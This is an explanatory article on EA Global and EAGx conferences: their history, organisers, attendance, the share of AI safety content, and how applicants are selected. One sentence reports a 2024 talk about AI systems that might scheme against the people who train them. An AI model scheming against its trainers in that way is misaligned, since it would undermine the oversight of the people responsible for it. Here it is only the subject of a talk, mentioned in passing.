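# EA Global and EAGx conferences as meeting places for AI safety hiring, funding and collaboration

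## What EA Global and EAGx are and who runs them

EA Global is a series of weekend conferences for people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to help others most with a given amount of money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, has run the series since 2015, recently three times a year in Britain and the United States. EAGx conferences are regional events run by local teams with CEA's money, brand and advice. Both series cover several subjects, including global poverty and farm animals. They have also become places where people who work on AI safety, or want to, look for jobs, grants and collaborators.

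### Effective altruism, its causes and AI safety

According to Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. He concludes that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so, and he applies this principle to famine on the other side of the world. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates the organised effective altruism (EA) movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities they can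 find. Effective altruists soon applied the same reasoning to careers, on the view that a person's work might do more good than their donations.

People in EA call the problems they work on "cause areas". They compare them by asking how much harm is at stake, how many others already work on the problem and how much extra effort would help. Global health is the oldest of the large cause areas. The charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell protect people from malaria with nets and seasonal drugs, supply vitamin A and give parents money for having their infants vaccinated (Olvera, 2026, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*). Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, puts donations to these charities at $1.4 billion and the expected number of lives saved at 340,000. Animal welfare is another cause area, and in EA it includes the welfare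 of farmed shrimp and insects. Another group of problems, called global catastrophic risks, consists of possible worldwide disasters, chiefly from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers try to build systems that reliably do what people intend, study what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Policy specialists draft rules for the companies that build the strongest systems and advise the governments that would enforce them. Nolan and Forlini write that many EA adherents think advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values, and that many have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Olvera, many members of the movement, including some who work on AI safety,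 do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in EA, but that global health has for years received much more money (AFP report, published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Outsiders mostly see EA's work on AI. During an argument over AI regulation in September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and other Trump administration officials attacked the movement in similar terms.

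### CEA and its three kinds of event

CEA began in Oxford in 2011. It runs the conferences, an online forum, a newsletter and introductory courses, and supports local and university groups. Since July 2025 it has also included EA Funds, which makes grants. CEA had 66 staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, according to a progress report on its strategy (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026). In February 2026 it was still legally a project of Effective Ventures, a charitable structure that once housed many EA organisations but by then housed only CEA. CEA hoped to become independent by mid-2026.

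AFP describes CEA as supporting the movement without directing it, which is fair as far as formal authority goes, since EA has no leader and nobody needs CEA's permission to start a project. But CEA has considerable influence through choosing whom to invite to the movement's main conferences, and its "stewardship" strategy gives it a leading role in setting common goals and steering towards them. In August 2024 it made a strategic choice that bears directly on AI, recommitting itself to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting EA's general principles rather than any single cause area.

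The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global directly, choosing the content, handling admissions and producing the event. According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, these conferences are mainly for people who have a solid understanding of EA's core ideas and already act on them, often in their jobs. Attendees come from all over the world.

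Local organisers handle all of those tasks for an EAGx, and CEA provides funding and support such as access to the conference app. The name follows the model of TED and TEDx talks. EAGx events admit a broader range of people than EA Global and give preference to those from the host country or region. Attendees include people still exploring EA and professionals who come to share research or give advice. Like EA Global, an EAGx lasts two or three days. *Upcoming conferences*, CEA's calendar, listed EAGx events for the second half of 2026 in places including Berkeley and Singapore.

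CEA introduced its newest format, the EA Summit, in 2024. Local organisers run these one-day events with CEA's support, and most attendees are new to effective altruism.

### A weekend at EA Global

A conference usually starts on a Friday. Levov, who attended the New York one in October 2025 as an outsider, checked in at a Sheraton and received a shirt saying that the world is awful, is better than it was and can be much better still. The next two days hold talks, panels, workshops and office hours, where attendees can put questions to a speaker or an adviser. The food is typically vegan. At London in 2025, the speakers included Ord, MacAskill and the economist Rachel Glennerster, and there was a panel on insect farming. More than 400 people attended the closing session, where MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed how EA relates to AI safety. Many attendees go to few of the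 talks and panels. Charlotte Darnell, a community liaison at CEA who has been to ten EA Globals, says some people immerse themselves in talks while others fill the weekend with back-to-back private conversations about jobs, projects and possible collaborators. Volunteers help run the event for one shift of four to six hours a day and attend as ordinary participants the rest of the time.

### From the first summits to the collapse of FTX

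EA Global grew out of the Effective Altruism Summit, which Leverage Research, a small research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran in 2013 and 2014 (it is unrelated to today's one-day EA Summits). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then took over the event and renamed it. The first EA Global, in August 2015, consisted of three conferences, in California, Oxford and Melbourne, all within a month. Staff recollections in CEA's anniversary post, *10 Years of EA Global*, suggest that the early years were rather improvised. Amy Labenz, who joined in 2016 and became director of events, recalls a tiny team with very little money. One reader who had been in Melbourne remembered being served carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus, and said the conference photograph shows many people who later became colleagues and close friends. The California event set off a public quarrel over how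 much attention AI deserved.

Regional conferences soon followed. Australia, which had hosted an EA Global in 2015, held its first EAGx in 2016, according to a commenter on *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx*. Some people travelled a long way to attend EA Global. Olvera, a diplomat posted to West Africa, flew to California for the 2017 conference a few months after reading a book on EA.

The pandemic pushed EA Global online in 2020. When CEA returned to a physical venue, in London in October 2021, it ran a hybrid conference, with about 900 people attending in person and 630 online. CEA's surveys ask attendees about new "connections", meaning people they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. In-person attendees made 10.24 on average, and online attendees made 2.41. People who travel to a conference may be keener to meet others in the first place, but that probably doesn't explain all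 of a fourfold gap.

The next year, CEA enlarged its events team and ran EA Global in London, San Francisco and Washington. EA had grown steadily and had money, a good part of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and then the movement's best-known donor. Angelina Li, who took over the conference content at about this time, gives an example from London of how a slot on the programme could help a charity. She put the co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, then little known, on a panel about aquatic animals. The host of a careers podcast later interviewed the charity, and by her account it began to get significant attention after that. Li adds that researchers, a charity incubator and several funders also helped.

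FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. EA lost a major donor and much of its reputation. Eli Nathan, who led five EA Globals across 2022 and 2023, remembers the budget and the community changing suddenly. The team spent 2023 looking for costs to cut. Engagement with CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. The series continued with three conferences a year, and in 2024 CEA devoted one of them to global catastrophic risks.

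### Recovery, and how big the conferences are

The decline ended in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers, from those who have read a few pages of its website to those in jobs it judges to be high-impact. It had aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10% in every tier, but the tiers grew by 20 to 25%. The lowest tier went from about 47,000 people to 58,000, and the tier that includes EA Global went from 3,900 to 4,900. CEA's total like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%. These figures count contact with one organisation's programmes, so they are weaker evidence of the size of EA as a whole. CEA was also trying harder to grow the community, in what it calls its first concerted effort to do so since FTX. Its goal for 2026 is growth of 10 to 15%.

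EA Global grew slightly faster than the rest, from 2,294 unique attendees in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, a rise of 28%. The London conference in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) by Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme. It was the largest EA Global until then and 12% larger than London the year before, which puts the 2024 figure at about 1,425. CEA's first EA Global in New York, held that October, was smaller. CEA reports that 78 people there took a full or trial giving pledge and that they made up 8% of attendees, so attendance must have been about a thousand.

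By August 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had run 24 EA Globals. It reports more than 18,000 attendees and more than 155,000 connections since 2018, or about 8.6 connections each. The 18,000 figure is best read as attendances rather than individual people, because many people return year after year. The number of connections is an estimate. For example, CEA's total of about 10,700 for London in 2021 matches the survey averages for in-person and online attendees multiplied by the number of each. Only some attendees fill in the survey (523 did at London in 2025, about a third), so the totals are too high if people who had a good weekend are more likely to answer. But the average of 8.6 includes the online years, which lower it.

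*Applications are now open for EA Global 2026!* (IvanB) announced the three conferences CEA planned for 2026: San Francisco in February, London at the end of May, and one on the US East Coast, which became New York in mid-October. Attendance for that year is much less certain than for 2025. Three weeks before London, *David Solar's Quick takes* (Solar, 2026) reported on behalf of the organisers that applications had already passed the previous year's number and that the event looked set to be the biggest yet, but this was a forecast, and not everyone who applies attends. After New York, Robinson cited the turnout as evidence that "We're on an up right now", but the eNCA article that quotes him gives no attendance figure. Despite the political attacks that autumn, several attendees spoke to AFP under their own names.

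The 2026 London conference also drew people from well outside the movement's own charities. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics and risks of AI, sent eight people. They met staff from the World Bank and the British government's AI safety institute, as well as from Epoch, a research organisation, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

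EA Global will return to San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027, at the Hilton Union Square, and to London on 28–30 May 2027, at the InterContinental hotel by the O2 arena. In July 2026 Solar wrote that CEA was still trying to confirm a third conference, again on the US East Coast.

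## How much of the conferences is about AI

### The 2015 dispute

People in EA have argued about AI's place at EA Global since the 2015 California conference, held at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August. Its most hyped event was a panel on the dangers of AI. Elon Musk sat on it with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had recently published a book about superintelligent machines; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Nate Soares, who ran a small research institute working on the problem.

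Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who agreed with EA's aims, came away from the conference worried. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reproduces the opening of his article about it. His main complaint was that AI was crowding out global poverty. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he blamed this on the dominance of white men from the technology industry, who he thought had become absorbed in ideas that reflected their own class and interests.

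Matthews also disliked how attendees defended the attention to AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) quotes the answer Matthews commonly got, which was that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk matters more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. If a donation raises the chance that those people will exist by one in 10⁴⁰, which is far too little to measure, it still adds a trillion lives on average, more than any malaria charity could save. Matthews objected that this logic could defend just about anything. Anyone who wants money can say that their project has some tiny chance of saving the future, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero.

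Two CEA staff members replied that EA was a "big tent" in which people who worked on AI were a minority. They pointed out that the AI panel came just after a featured talk by Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, and that several other speakers had talked about animals. They agreed with Matthews that nobody should call global poverty a "rounding error", as he had heard multiple attendees do. They added that people who escape hunger and disease become better educated and more productive, so fighting poverty also helps the long-term future. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* was less conciliatory. Its author admired Matthews's earlier articles on EA but thought that errors of fact and thin background research had spoiled much of his argument about AI.

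CEA's staff were right that the programme was more varied than Vox readers might have thought. But Matthews was mostly worried about what excited people and what they said to him between sessions, which a list of speakers doesn't show.

### Sessions, causes and jobs

There is little data on how much of the conferences is about AI. AI's share could mean the share of sessions about AI, of attendees who think AI is the most important cause, or of attendees who work on it, and these can differ a good deal. CEA doesn't seem to publish regular figures for any of them, and its tenth-anniversary totals don't break down attendees by cause (CEA, 2025).

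The only official count of sessions appears to be for 2023, and Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, gave it in August 2024. On the three main stages at the 2023 EA Globals, 33% of the content was cross-cause, covering how to compare causes, build skills and make EA grow. Of the remainder, 64% was about reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. These are about 43%, 14% and 10% of all main-stage content. Robinson doesn't separate AI from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so AI's share was probably somewhat below 43%, though some cross-cause sessions may also have discussed it.

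The organisers of EAGxCambridge, a regional conference in Britain the same year, did count AI separately. Excluding meetups, they had 9 talks or workshops on AI, 4 on biosecurity, 6 on other existential risks, 4 on global health and 4 on animals. The largest group, with 15, was about EA itself.

The best evidence on attendees' jobs is informal. *A quick poll of 105 people at EAG on Friday evening* reports what attendees at one EA Global said they worked on. Thirty-two of them (30%) said AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or AI governance. Fifteen said community building, 10 said animals, 10 said a mixture of biological risks and general work on the long-term future, and 5 said global health, longevity or mental health. Another 11 didn't know yet or weren't doing anything yet. People in one room on one evening aren't a random sample, but there is no obvious reason why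 AI people would have been overrepresented, since the only competing events at that hour were meetups for parents and for high-school students. If anything, 30% may be a little low, because some of the 7 people who answered "law or policy" could have been working on AI policy.

| | Catastrophic risks, including AI | AI alone | Global health | Animals | Cross-cause, or EA itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
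| EA Globals in 2023, main-stage content | 43% | not given | 14% | 10% | 33% |
| EAGxCambridge 2023, 42 talks and workshops | 45% | 21% | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| Friday-evening poll, 105 attendees | 40% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The Cambridge percentages are shares of the 42 sessions in the categories above, and there may have been a few other sessions. Even so, the programme that local volunteers put together closely resembled the one from CEA's staff.

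Global health seems to get more attention in the programme than from attendees. Before one of the Boston conferences, the organisers told a prospective attendee that roughly 10% of people there would focus on it. London is reputed to be the broadest EA Global. Even so, when the EA Global team announced the 2024 conferences, it expected most London attendees to focus on AI and other catastrophic risks, but planned to give those subjects only about half of the content.

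Surveys of the whole movement help explain attendees' interests, although many respondents may never go to a conference. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* covers the 2024 EA Survey, which was for anyone involved in EA. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Ratings for most causes rose until about 2020, but several, including those for climate change and nuclear security, have since dropped to their lowest levels. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them. When respondents in 2024 had to name a single top cause, 31% chose AI risk and 29% chose global health.

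Timmerman (2025), in *Mapping the EA Community*, tried to measure the same thing using the conference profiles of 650 people at EAGxAmsterdam. Timmerman used a language model and older text-analysis software to extract the causes that people mentioned, and compared the subjects they knew about with those they wanted to learn about. Academia was popular in both categories, and AI strategy was becoming more popular. Attendees describe their interests and their experience in the same profile, so it is hard to tell people who are only curious about AI from people who work on it. Timmerman also notes that the older software treated almost any proper noun as a cause.

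### The 2024 conference on catastrophic risks

In February 2024 CEA devoted a whole EA Global, in the San Francisco Bay Area, to global catastrophic risks. The programme included policy and community building related to those risks, but not poverty or farm animal welfare.

EA Global gave three reasons beforehand. First, most of the money came from funders who wanted to get more people working on GCRs, and they were more enthusiastic about a test of this kind than about a general conference. Second, most of the events team leaned towards GCRs, though most were also enthusiastic about general events and events for other causes. Third, the Bay Area conferences already attracted mainly people interested in GCRs, especially AI safety. Attendees from other fields had told CEA that they got less out of these events because so few of their colleagues came. A clear label would at least let them know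 what to expect.

CEA kept the EA name because creating a new brand would have been a lot of work for a trial, and because keeping it allowed one application form for all the year's conferences. It also doubted that a "GCRs Global" would attract many new people, since hardly anyone outside EA thinks of AI, pandemics and nuclear war as one field. An AI safety conference looked more likely to attract them, but the events team had no AI experts and would have needed a partner. CEA chose "global catastrophic" over "existential" because most of the advisers it polled preferred it. The term also covers nuclear war and lesser disasters from AI or biotechnology, which might not threaten humanity's survival.

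Readers disagreed about the announcement. One, who ran another community-building organisation, called it corrosive to a big-tent movement and wanted CEA to leave single causes to others. Another thought the decision natural, given how the last couple of Bay Area conferences had gone, but regretted that the Americas might have no general EA Global that year. CEA put the chance of one at slightly over 50%, and eventually scheduled two standard conferences for later in 2024. A third reader worried that AI and biological risks would leave too little room for nuclear war, volcanoes and the possible suffering of digital minds. CEA replied that it was open to such subjects if it could find good speakers.

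The conference drew 820 people, 47 of them volunteers. Joe Carlsmith spoke about AI systems that might scheme against the people who train them, Tessa Alexanian spoke about preventing engineered pandemics, and a panel discussed how to communicate about global catastrophic risks. By the time EA Global (2024) published the feedback survey results, 184 attendees (22%) had responded, a lower rate than usual. Of these, 37% rated the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about the same and 9% less valuable. The remaining 20% had never been to one. Among respondents who could compare the two, 46% rated this conference more valuable and 11% less valuable.

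The other measures were mixed. Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the event at an average of 8.78 on a scale from 0 to 10, up from 8.54 at the 2023 Bay Area conference. They booked an average of 6.73 private meetings each through the conference app, up from 5.26. But they made fewer new connections (9.05, down from 11.5), and fewer that they thought might lead to something like a job or a collaborator (4.15, down from 4.8). Both connection figures look typical compared with the average for all three EA Globals in 2023.

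About 90% of respondents thought it more likely than not that they would have come to a general conference on the same dates, and about half of all respondents put the chance at 90% or higher. So the theme probably brought in few people who would otherwise have stayed away. The 9% is a poor guide to how many people the theme kept away, because someone who works on malaria or caged hens and stayed at home for that reason would not have filled in the survey. The 37% is more informative, since it comes from the people the event was meant for, but it also depends on who replied.

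One commenter on the review, who cared about global catastrophic risks, complained that the conference focused too much on AI and too little on the other risks, and suggested that an AI safety event without the EA name might attract far more people.

### What moves the share

A conference's programme depends partly on whom the organisers invite and who accepts. Since 2018 CEA has consulted an advisory board of people with expertise in different causes, which had 36 members when CEA described the process in a post on the 2022 conferences. According to the post, the events team first contacts a few groups, including well-known speakers who get many other invitations. It tracks the number of speakers for each cause in a spreadsheet and adjusts later invitations according to who has accepted. CEA aims for a wide range of topics but doesn't say what share each cause should have.

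The EAGxCambridge team's internal plan ranked AI, global health and biosecurity joint first, with animals just below. The team lead, who also led content, wanted newcomers to see EA as an open question rather than a body of knowledge to absorb, and later judged that the conference had failed on cause diversity.

| Subject | People invited | Share interested |
|---|---|---|
| EA itself | 26 | 65% |
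| AI | 23 | 39% |
| Catastrophic risks other than AI | 23 | 48% |
| Global health and development | 14 | 43% |
| Animals | 13 | 46% |
| Other | 4 | 25% |

AI got more sessions because the team invited more AI specialists, even though they were slightly less willing to come than people in global health or animal welfare. One member of the content team worked in AI safety, and about halfway through, the team leader asked this person to specialise in AI speakers. The leader covered every other cause alongside many other duties. Not long before the conference, the programme looked thin, so the team sent out a large batch of invitations from lists that by then contained many AI names. The leader described this as a choice to have plenty of content even if the programme was less balanced. A disappointed reader who worked in global health was somewhat relieved to learn that the imbalance was unplanned.

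The people who run EA Global also influence its focus. Robinson lists staff opinions first among several factors behind CEA's choices between causes. In an informal survey in 2023, CEA staff most often picked existential risk as a priority, followed by AI in particular.

Most of CEA's funding came from the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA community building, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The team's main concern is emerging technology. Robinson didn't think CEA had to share all of its funder's priorities, but he thought it would probably be wrong to spend this team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also pointed out that CEA had to do well on the measures its funders cared about if it wanted more money later. He hoped to find a wider range of donors, though he expected some of them to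 be less willing to pay for community building.

Robinson's account is unusually frank for a chief executive, and it makes the funder's influence hard to deny. Open Philanthropy seems to influence CEA through incentives and through what CEA feels entitled to spend the money on. Nothing in the account suggests that Open Philanthropy picked speakers. But grants from GCR funders also help to pay for programmes that serve the rest of EA, as EA Global noted when it announced the GCR conference. CEA had never raised much from donors who put farm animals or global health first. By that account, a grant meant largely for AI safety and related causes was also paying for panels on farm animals and global health.

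CEA has also deferred to experienced people in EA organisations, who favour AI much more than EA's members do. In August 2023, 41 people due to attend the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering for those who run EA's community-building work, said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to people alive in the near term and 12% to animals. People in EA generally, asked a similar question in another survey, gave 23% to AI risk, 30% to global health and 24% to farmed and wild animals. The forum's respondents also said their own organisations tended moderately to defer to Open Philanthropy on priorities (4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). Robinson warned that relying on such surveys could become circular, because organisers who cite one as a reason to emphasise existential risk may invite more people who work on it next time, and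 those people will then answer the next survey.

The same thing can happen with attendees. People who work on AI come because others in their field will be there, while someone in global health who hears that only a tenth of attendees share their field may go to a different conference. CEA can then truthfully say that it is responding to demand.

### "Principles-first" and its critics

CEA's principles-first policy runs counter to this focus on AI. Robinson named four principles. The first is scope sensitivity, the idea that saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten. The second is a "scout mindset", which means trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas. The third is impartiality, which means helping those who need it most, including people in poor countries, animals and future generations. The fourth is recognizing that time and money spent on one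 problem can't go to another. EA Global admissions also follow the policy, so applicants may work on any cause they can make the case for.

But Robinson said that "principles-first" didn't mean "principles only". He thought a movement that never picked problems to work on would achieve nothing, so CEA had to choose among them. He acknowledged that AI safety had received more attention than any other cause in those choices and expected that to continue, though he sometimes worried that it could go too far. Many attendees at the 2024 London conference, where he gave the opening speech, noticed the tension between a conference for all causes and a chief executive who expected AI to remain the main one.

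Some of them wanted CEA to drop either the name or the emphasis. One critic of the policy imagined a Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. It hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its flagship medical conferences to cardiology. The critic's only objection was that such an organisation shouldn't have a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine.

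The strength of this criticism depends on whom EA Global belongs to. Robinson wrote that he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers", and rejected simply copying the priorities in community surveys because respondents haven't all thought equally hard about the question. A sympathetic commenter added that anyone who dislikes EA Global's choices can run another conference, so long as CEA doesn't obstruct other events on the same weekend. A member of the team that founded EA Global disagreed, saying that CEA had taken over the original summit from Leverage Research because both sides wanted one central annual gathering, and that CEA had leaned heavily on its position as the community's coordinator. I think this history supports the critics to the extent that a central gathering owes its members a hearing, but it doesn't settle how many sessions each cause should get.

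Others think AI deserves even more attention. One attendee in 2024 argued that a crowded AI programme at EA Global doesn't show whether the world neglects the problem. If AI safety ought to get as much attention as climate change, even a conference entirely about AI would leave it far short. The case for AI also doesn't have to rest on 10⁵² future people, as it did in the conversations that alarmed Matthews. Another commenter, who put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.1%, pointed out that a 1% chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion). This argument is much stronger than the one Matthews heard, but it still depends on more people and money noticeably reducing the risk. Someone who doubts that they would can reasonably prefer to fund malaria nets.

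There is also a practical case for splitting up the conferences. An animal advocate said, when CEA announced the GCR event, that EA Global felt like three or four barely related conferences in the same building. When someone who worked on animals met a stranger who worked on AI, they would end up talking about the food. EA Global was no help when the advocate was considering a move into AI, because the advocate had animal people to meet all weekend and the AI specialists were probably just as busy. The advocate thought a local EA member could have answered beginners' questions without anyone having to fly.

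Robinson defends mixed events by citing cases where the mixing worked. AI safety advocates have asked animal campaigners, who have long experience of pressing companies to change, how to approach regulation and get AI labs to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He also offered himself as an example. He once considered AI safety a delusion of privileged people in the Bay Area, and a friend tried for years to persuade him otherwise without success. He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people in EA who took AI seriously but were often vegans and gave a tenth of their income to the poor. His experience suggests that general events may bring people into AI safety who would never go to an AI conference, though it will do little to reassure anyone who fears that this is the purpose of the general events.

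Despite their interest in AI, the leaders at the 2023 forum leaned against replacing every EA Global with conferences on particular causes, rating their agreement with the proposal at an average of 3.1 out of 7.

### The return to all causes in 2025 and 2026

CEA did not repeat the experiment. In January 2025, a reader who advised local members asked whether people interested in global health or animals should go to EA Global again, since the listing for the February conference no longer mentioned GCRs. Robinson replied that neither that conference nor any other that CEA had planned would have a cause focus, and that people from both fields were welcome (Haupt, 2025, *EAGs are back to being a cause area buffet?*).

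Soon afterwards 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had introduced many people to EA, shifted its focus to AI. Robinson's chief of staff responded that CEA's approach had not changed. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, called the principles-first policy a "doubling down on the status quo" and kept EA Global among CEA's main programmes. The shift by 80,000 Hours makes the general conferences more important to anyone who wants EA to remain a movement of several causes.

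The conferences still cover AI, as the closing session in London in 2025 showed. But EA Global announced its 2026 conferences without a theme, and *Upcoming conferences* lists the events of late 2026 and the EA Globals of 2027 only by location.

Two accounts of the 2026 London conference focus on different subjects. MIT FutureTech reported much excitement about its research among people in AI economics, AI safety and AI governance. *EAG London 2026*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is mostly about animals. It describes people who had left prestigious careers to develop cultivated meat, a writer concerned about what artificial light does to moths, and Lewis Bollard, a prominent figure in farm-animal welfare. Both accounts are probably accurate, since attendees largely choose whom they meet.

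Nobody seems to have published a count of sessions by cause for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether AI's share has grown since 2023. Such a count would also be harder to make now because some topics span more than one cause. For example, Bollard told the blogger that factory farming might well survive the arrival of AI as capable as people, and a talk on that subject could be counted under either animals or AI.

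## How applicants are selected

CEA decides who can attend EA Global. Admission is easier to get than many people in EA assume. In 2024 CEA approved about 84% of applicants.

### From form to decision

Applicants fill in an online form about what they have done to help others, what they plan to do next and how EA ideas have shaped those choices. CEA doesn't care about style and accepts bullet points. *Apply to attend an EA conference!*, an invitation from 2022, put the time needed at 10 minutes, but one regular attendee reported spending three hours or more on an application. Another was shocked by this because the application came down to three short questions. Applicants can also ask for travel money or offer to volunteer, and neither affects their chances of admission.

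A December 2024 post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes the next steps. One member of the admissions team reads each application, and one or two others also read it if it is borderline. Reviewers may search online for the applicant and any organisations involved, look at LinkedIn profiles and sometimes contact references. CEA therefore advises applicants to give names, such as that of the 80,000 Hours careers adviser who suggested the conference, so that the team can check. If the team needs more information to decide, it asks for it without saying what is missing.

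Most applicants hear back within 10 working days, according to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*. CEA invites some people directly, mainly staff of relevant organisations and others who it thinks would add a lot to the event. It sometimes asks the leaders of local EA groups to recommend members, but turns down some of those recommended.

If an applicant agrees, CEA may also pass their details from the form to EA organisations that are hiring or looking for guests for a themed event.

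CEA generally doesn't explain why it rejects an applicant. Applicants can email new information, but decisions rarely change. CEA stresses that a rejection applies to one conference and shouldn't put funders or employers off the applicant. It tells only people who need to know about a rejection.

### The two main criteria

CEA's first criterion is "EA context", meaning how well the applicant understands EA's core ideas and has engaged with them. Fellowships, reading groups and research programmes count as evidence, but CEA cares more about what applicants have understood than how long they have spent in EA. Applicants can disagree with prevailing views. CEA gives the example of someone working on an unusual cause. If they acknowledge that most people in EA don't prioritise it and explain why they think this is a mistake, the team will see a thoughtful disagreement. But the team may suspect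 that they have misunderstood EA's principles if they write that the cause is "obviously in line with EA principles".

The second criterion is whether the applicant wants to, and can, make progress in a career that does a lot of good or help others do so. The team looks at past actions as well as plans, and considers whether the applicant would gain or contribute enough at the conference. The plans can be uncertain. CEA's example is someone about to finish a PhD in molecular biology who leans towards work on alternative proteins but is also exploring biosecurity. The team can follow this applicant's reasoning even though they haven't chosen a career.

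Experience can make up for a lack of EA context. CEA sometimes approves people with long experience in a relevant field, such as more than 15 years in non-profit governance and operations, especially if few people in EA have that experience. It also makes exceptions for people with unusual resources or influence, such as good connections in philanthropic organisations. In 2024 it began to give EA context less weight for anyone with significant work experience, because it wanted more mid- and late-career attendees. Other attendees seek these people out most, since they can offer mentoring and jobs.

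Most rejections are for poor fit with the event. CEA turns down people who mainly want to learn or to meet like-minded people, because it sees EA Global primarily as a professional event. It also turns down people whose plans are unclear or don't match their skills, and people whose goals have no obvious connection to EA and who don't explain one. One of its examples is an applicant who plans to improve the world by volunteering at the local animal shelter. The team may also consider whether applicants seem open to changing their minds.

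CEA rejects a few applicants because of their conduct. It may turn someone down for rudeness or excessive self-promotion at an earlier event, although it looks for signs of improvement if they apply again. It refuses people when it has serious concerns about them, such as harassment or fraud.

CEA acknowledges that these judgements are partly subjective and that it makes mistakes. It also withholds some details of the process because it worries that applicants would tailor their answers.

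### Two applicants in AI safety

In one of CEA's examples of a weak application, the applicant writes, "I plan to start an AI safety organisation," but gives no details or evidence of relevant experience. The application fails on the second criterion because the team can't tell what the organisation would do, why it would help or whether the applicant could run it. It also does little to meet the first, since it shows only that the applicant has heard of a cause that is popular in EA.

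The same person might get in if they added a few lines saying that they have spent two years testing language models for dangerous abilities, want to offer such tests to small companies, and hope to meet funders and people who have founded similar organisations. The team could then assess the plan, though it might still be a bad one.

A machine learning engineer who has built recommendation systems for 12 years but discovered EA a month ago, for example, would have little EA context. The engineer could still benefit from the exception for experience and from the lighter weight that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has given to context since 2024. CEA adjusted the bar for people who could fill skills gaps but hadn't yet engaged deeply with EA, according to its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*.

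The engineer still has to meet the second criterion. An application that said only "I find AI fascinating and want to learn about the risks" would probably fail, because it gives learning as the only reason to attend. The engineer would have a much better chance if they named one or two kinds of safety work they might move into and offered to advise younger attendees on engineering careers.

It is less clear whether CEA would treat machine learning as a scarce skill. In 2019 it said that following a crowded path might count against an applicant, and gave the early stages of a move into machine learning as an example. An applicant with twelve years of experience is past that stage, and CEA's exception favours neglected skills but does not require them.

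### Approval rates since 2019

CEA has published the number of applicants and the share it approved for every year from 2019 to 2024 except 2020. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of approvals.

| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approval rate | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 67.69% | 957 | 457 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 91.91% | 1,625 | 143 |
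| 2022 | Washington, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 75.95% | 4,548 | 1,440 |
| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76.16% | 3,074 | 962 |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84.45% | 2,922 | 538 |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend online.

A rejection in 2019 meant something different from one in 2024. West, Mayhew and Wise wrote in *More info on EA Global admissions* (2019) that the typical person they turned down was a dedicated effective altruist doing valuable things. Places were scarce, and CEA had kept recent events to between 500 and 650 people after some people found the 2016 conference, with about 1,000 attendees, too big. For the San Francisco conference planned for March 2020, the main constraint was seating at lunch. Even after buying out the restaurant next door, CEA had seats for only 550 people, and the events team spent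 a month finding ways to fit in 70 more.

With so few places, CEA might turn someone down because many people from their local group had applied, because they had already attended several times, or because nobody at the conference was likely to be much help in their field. A staff member said that choices between similar applicants, such as students from the same university group, were fairly arbitrary. CEA once rejected someone who joined Open Philanthropy less than two years later.

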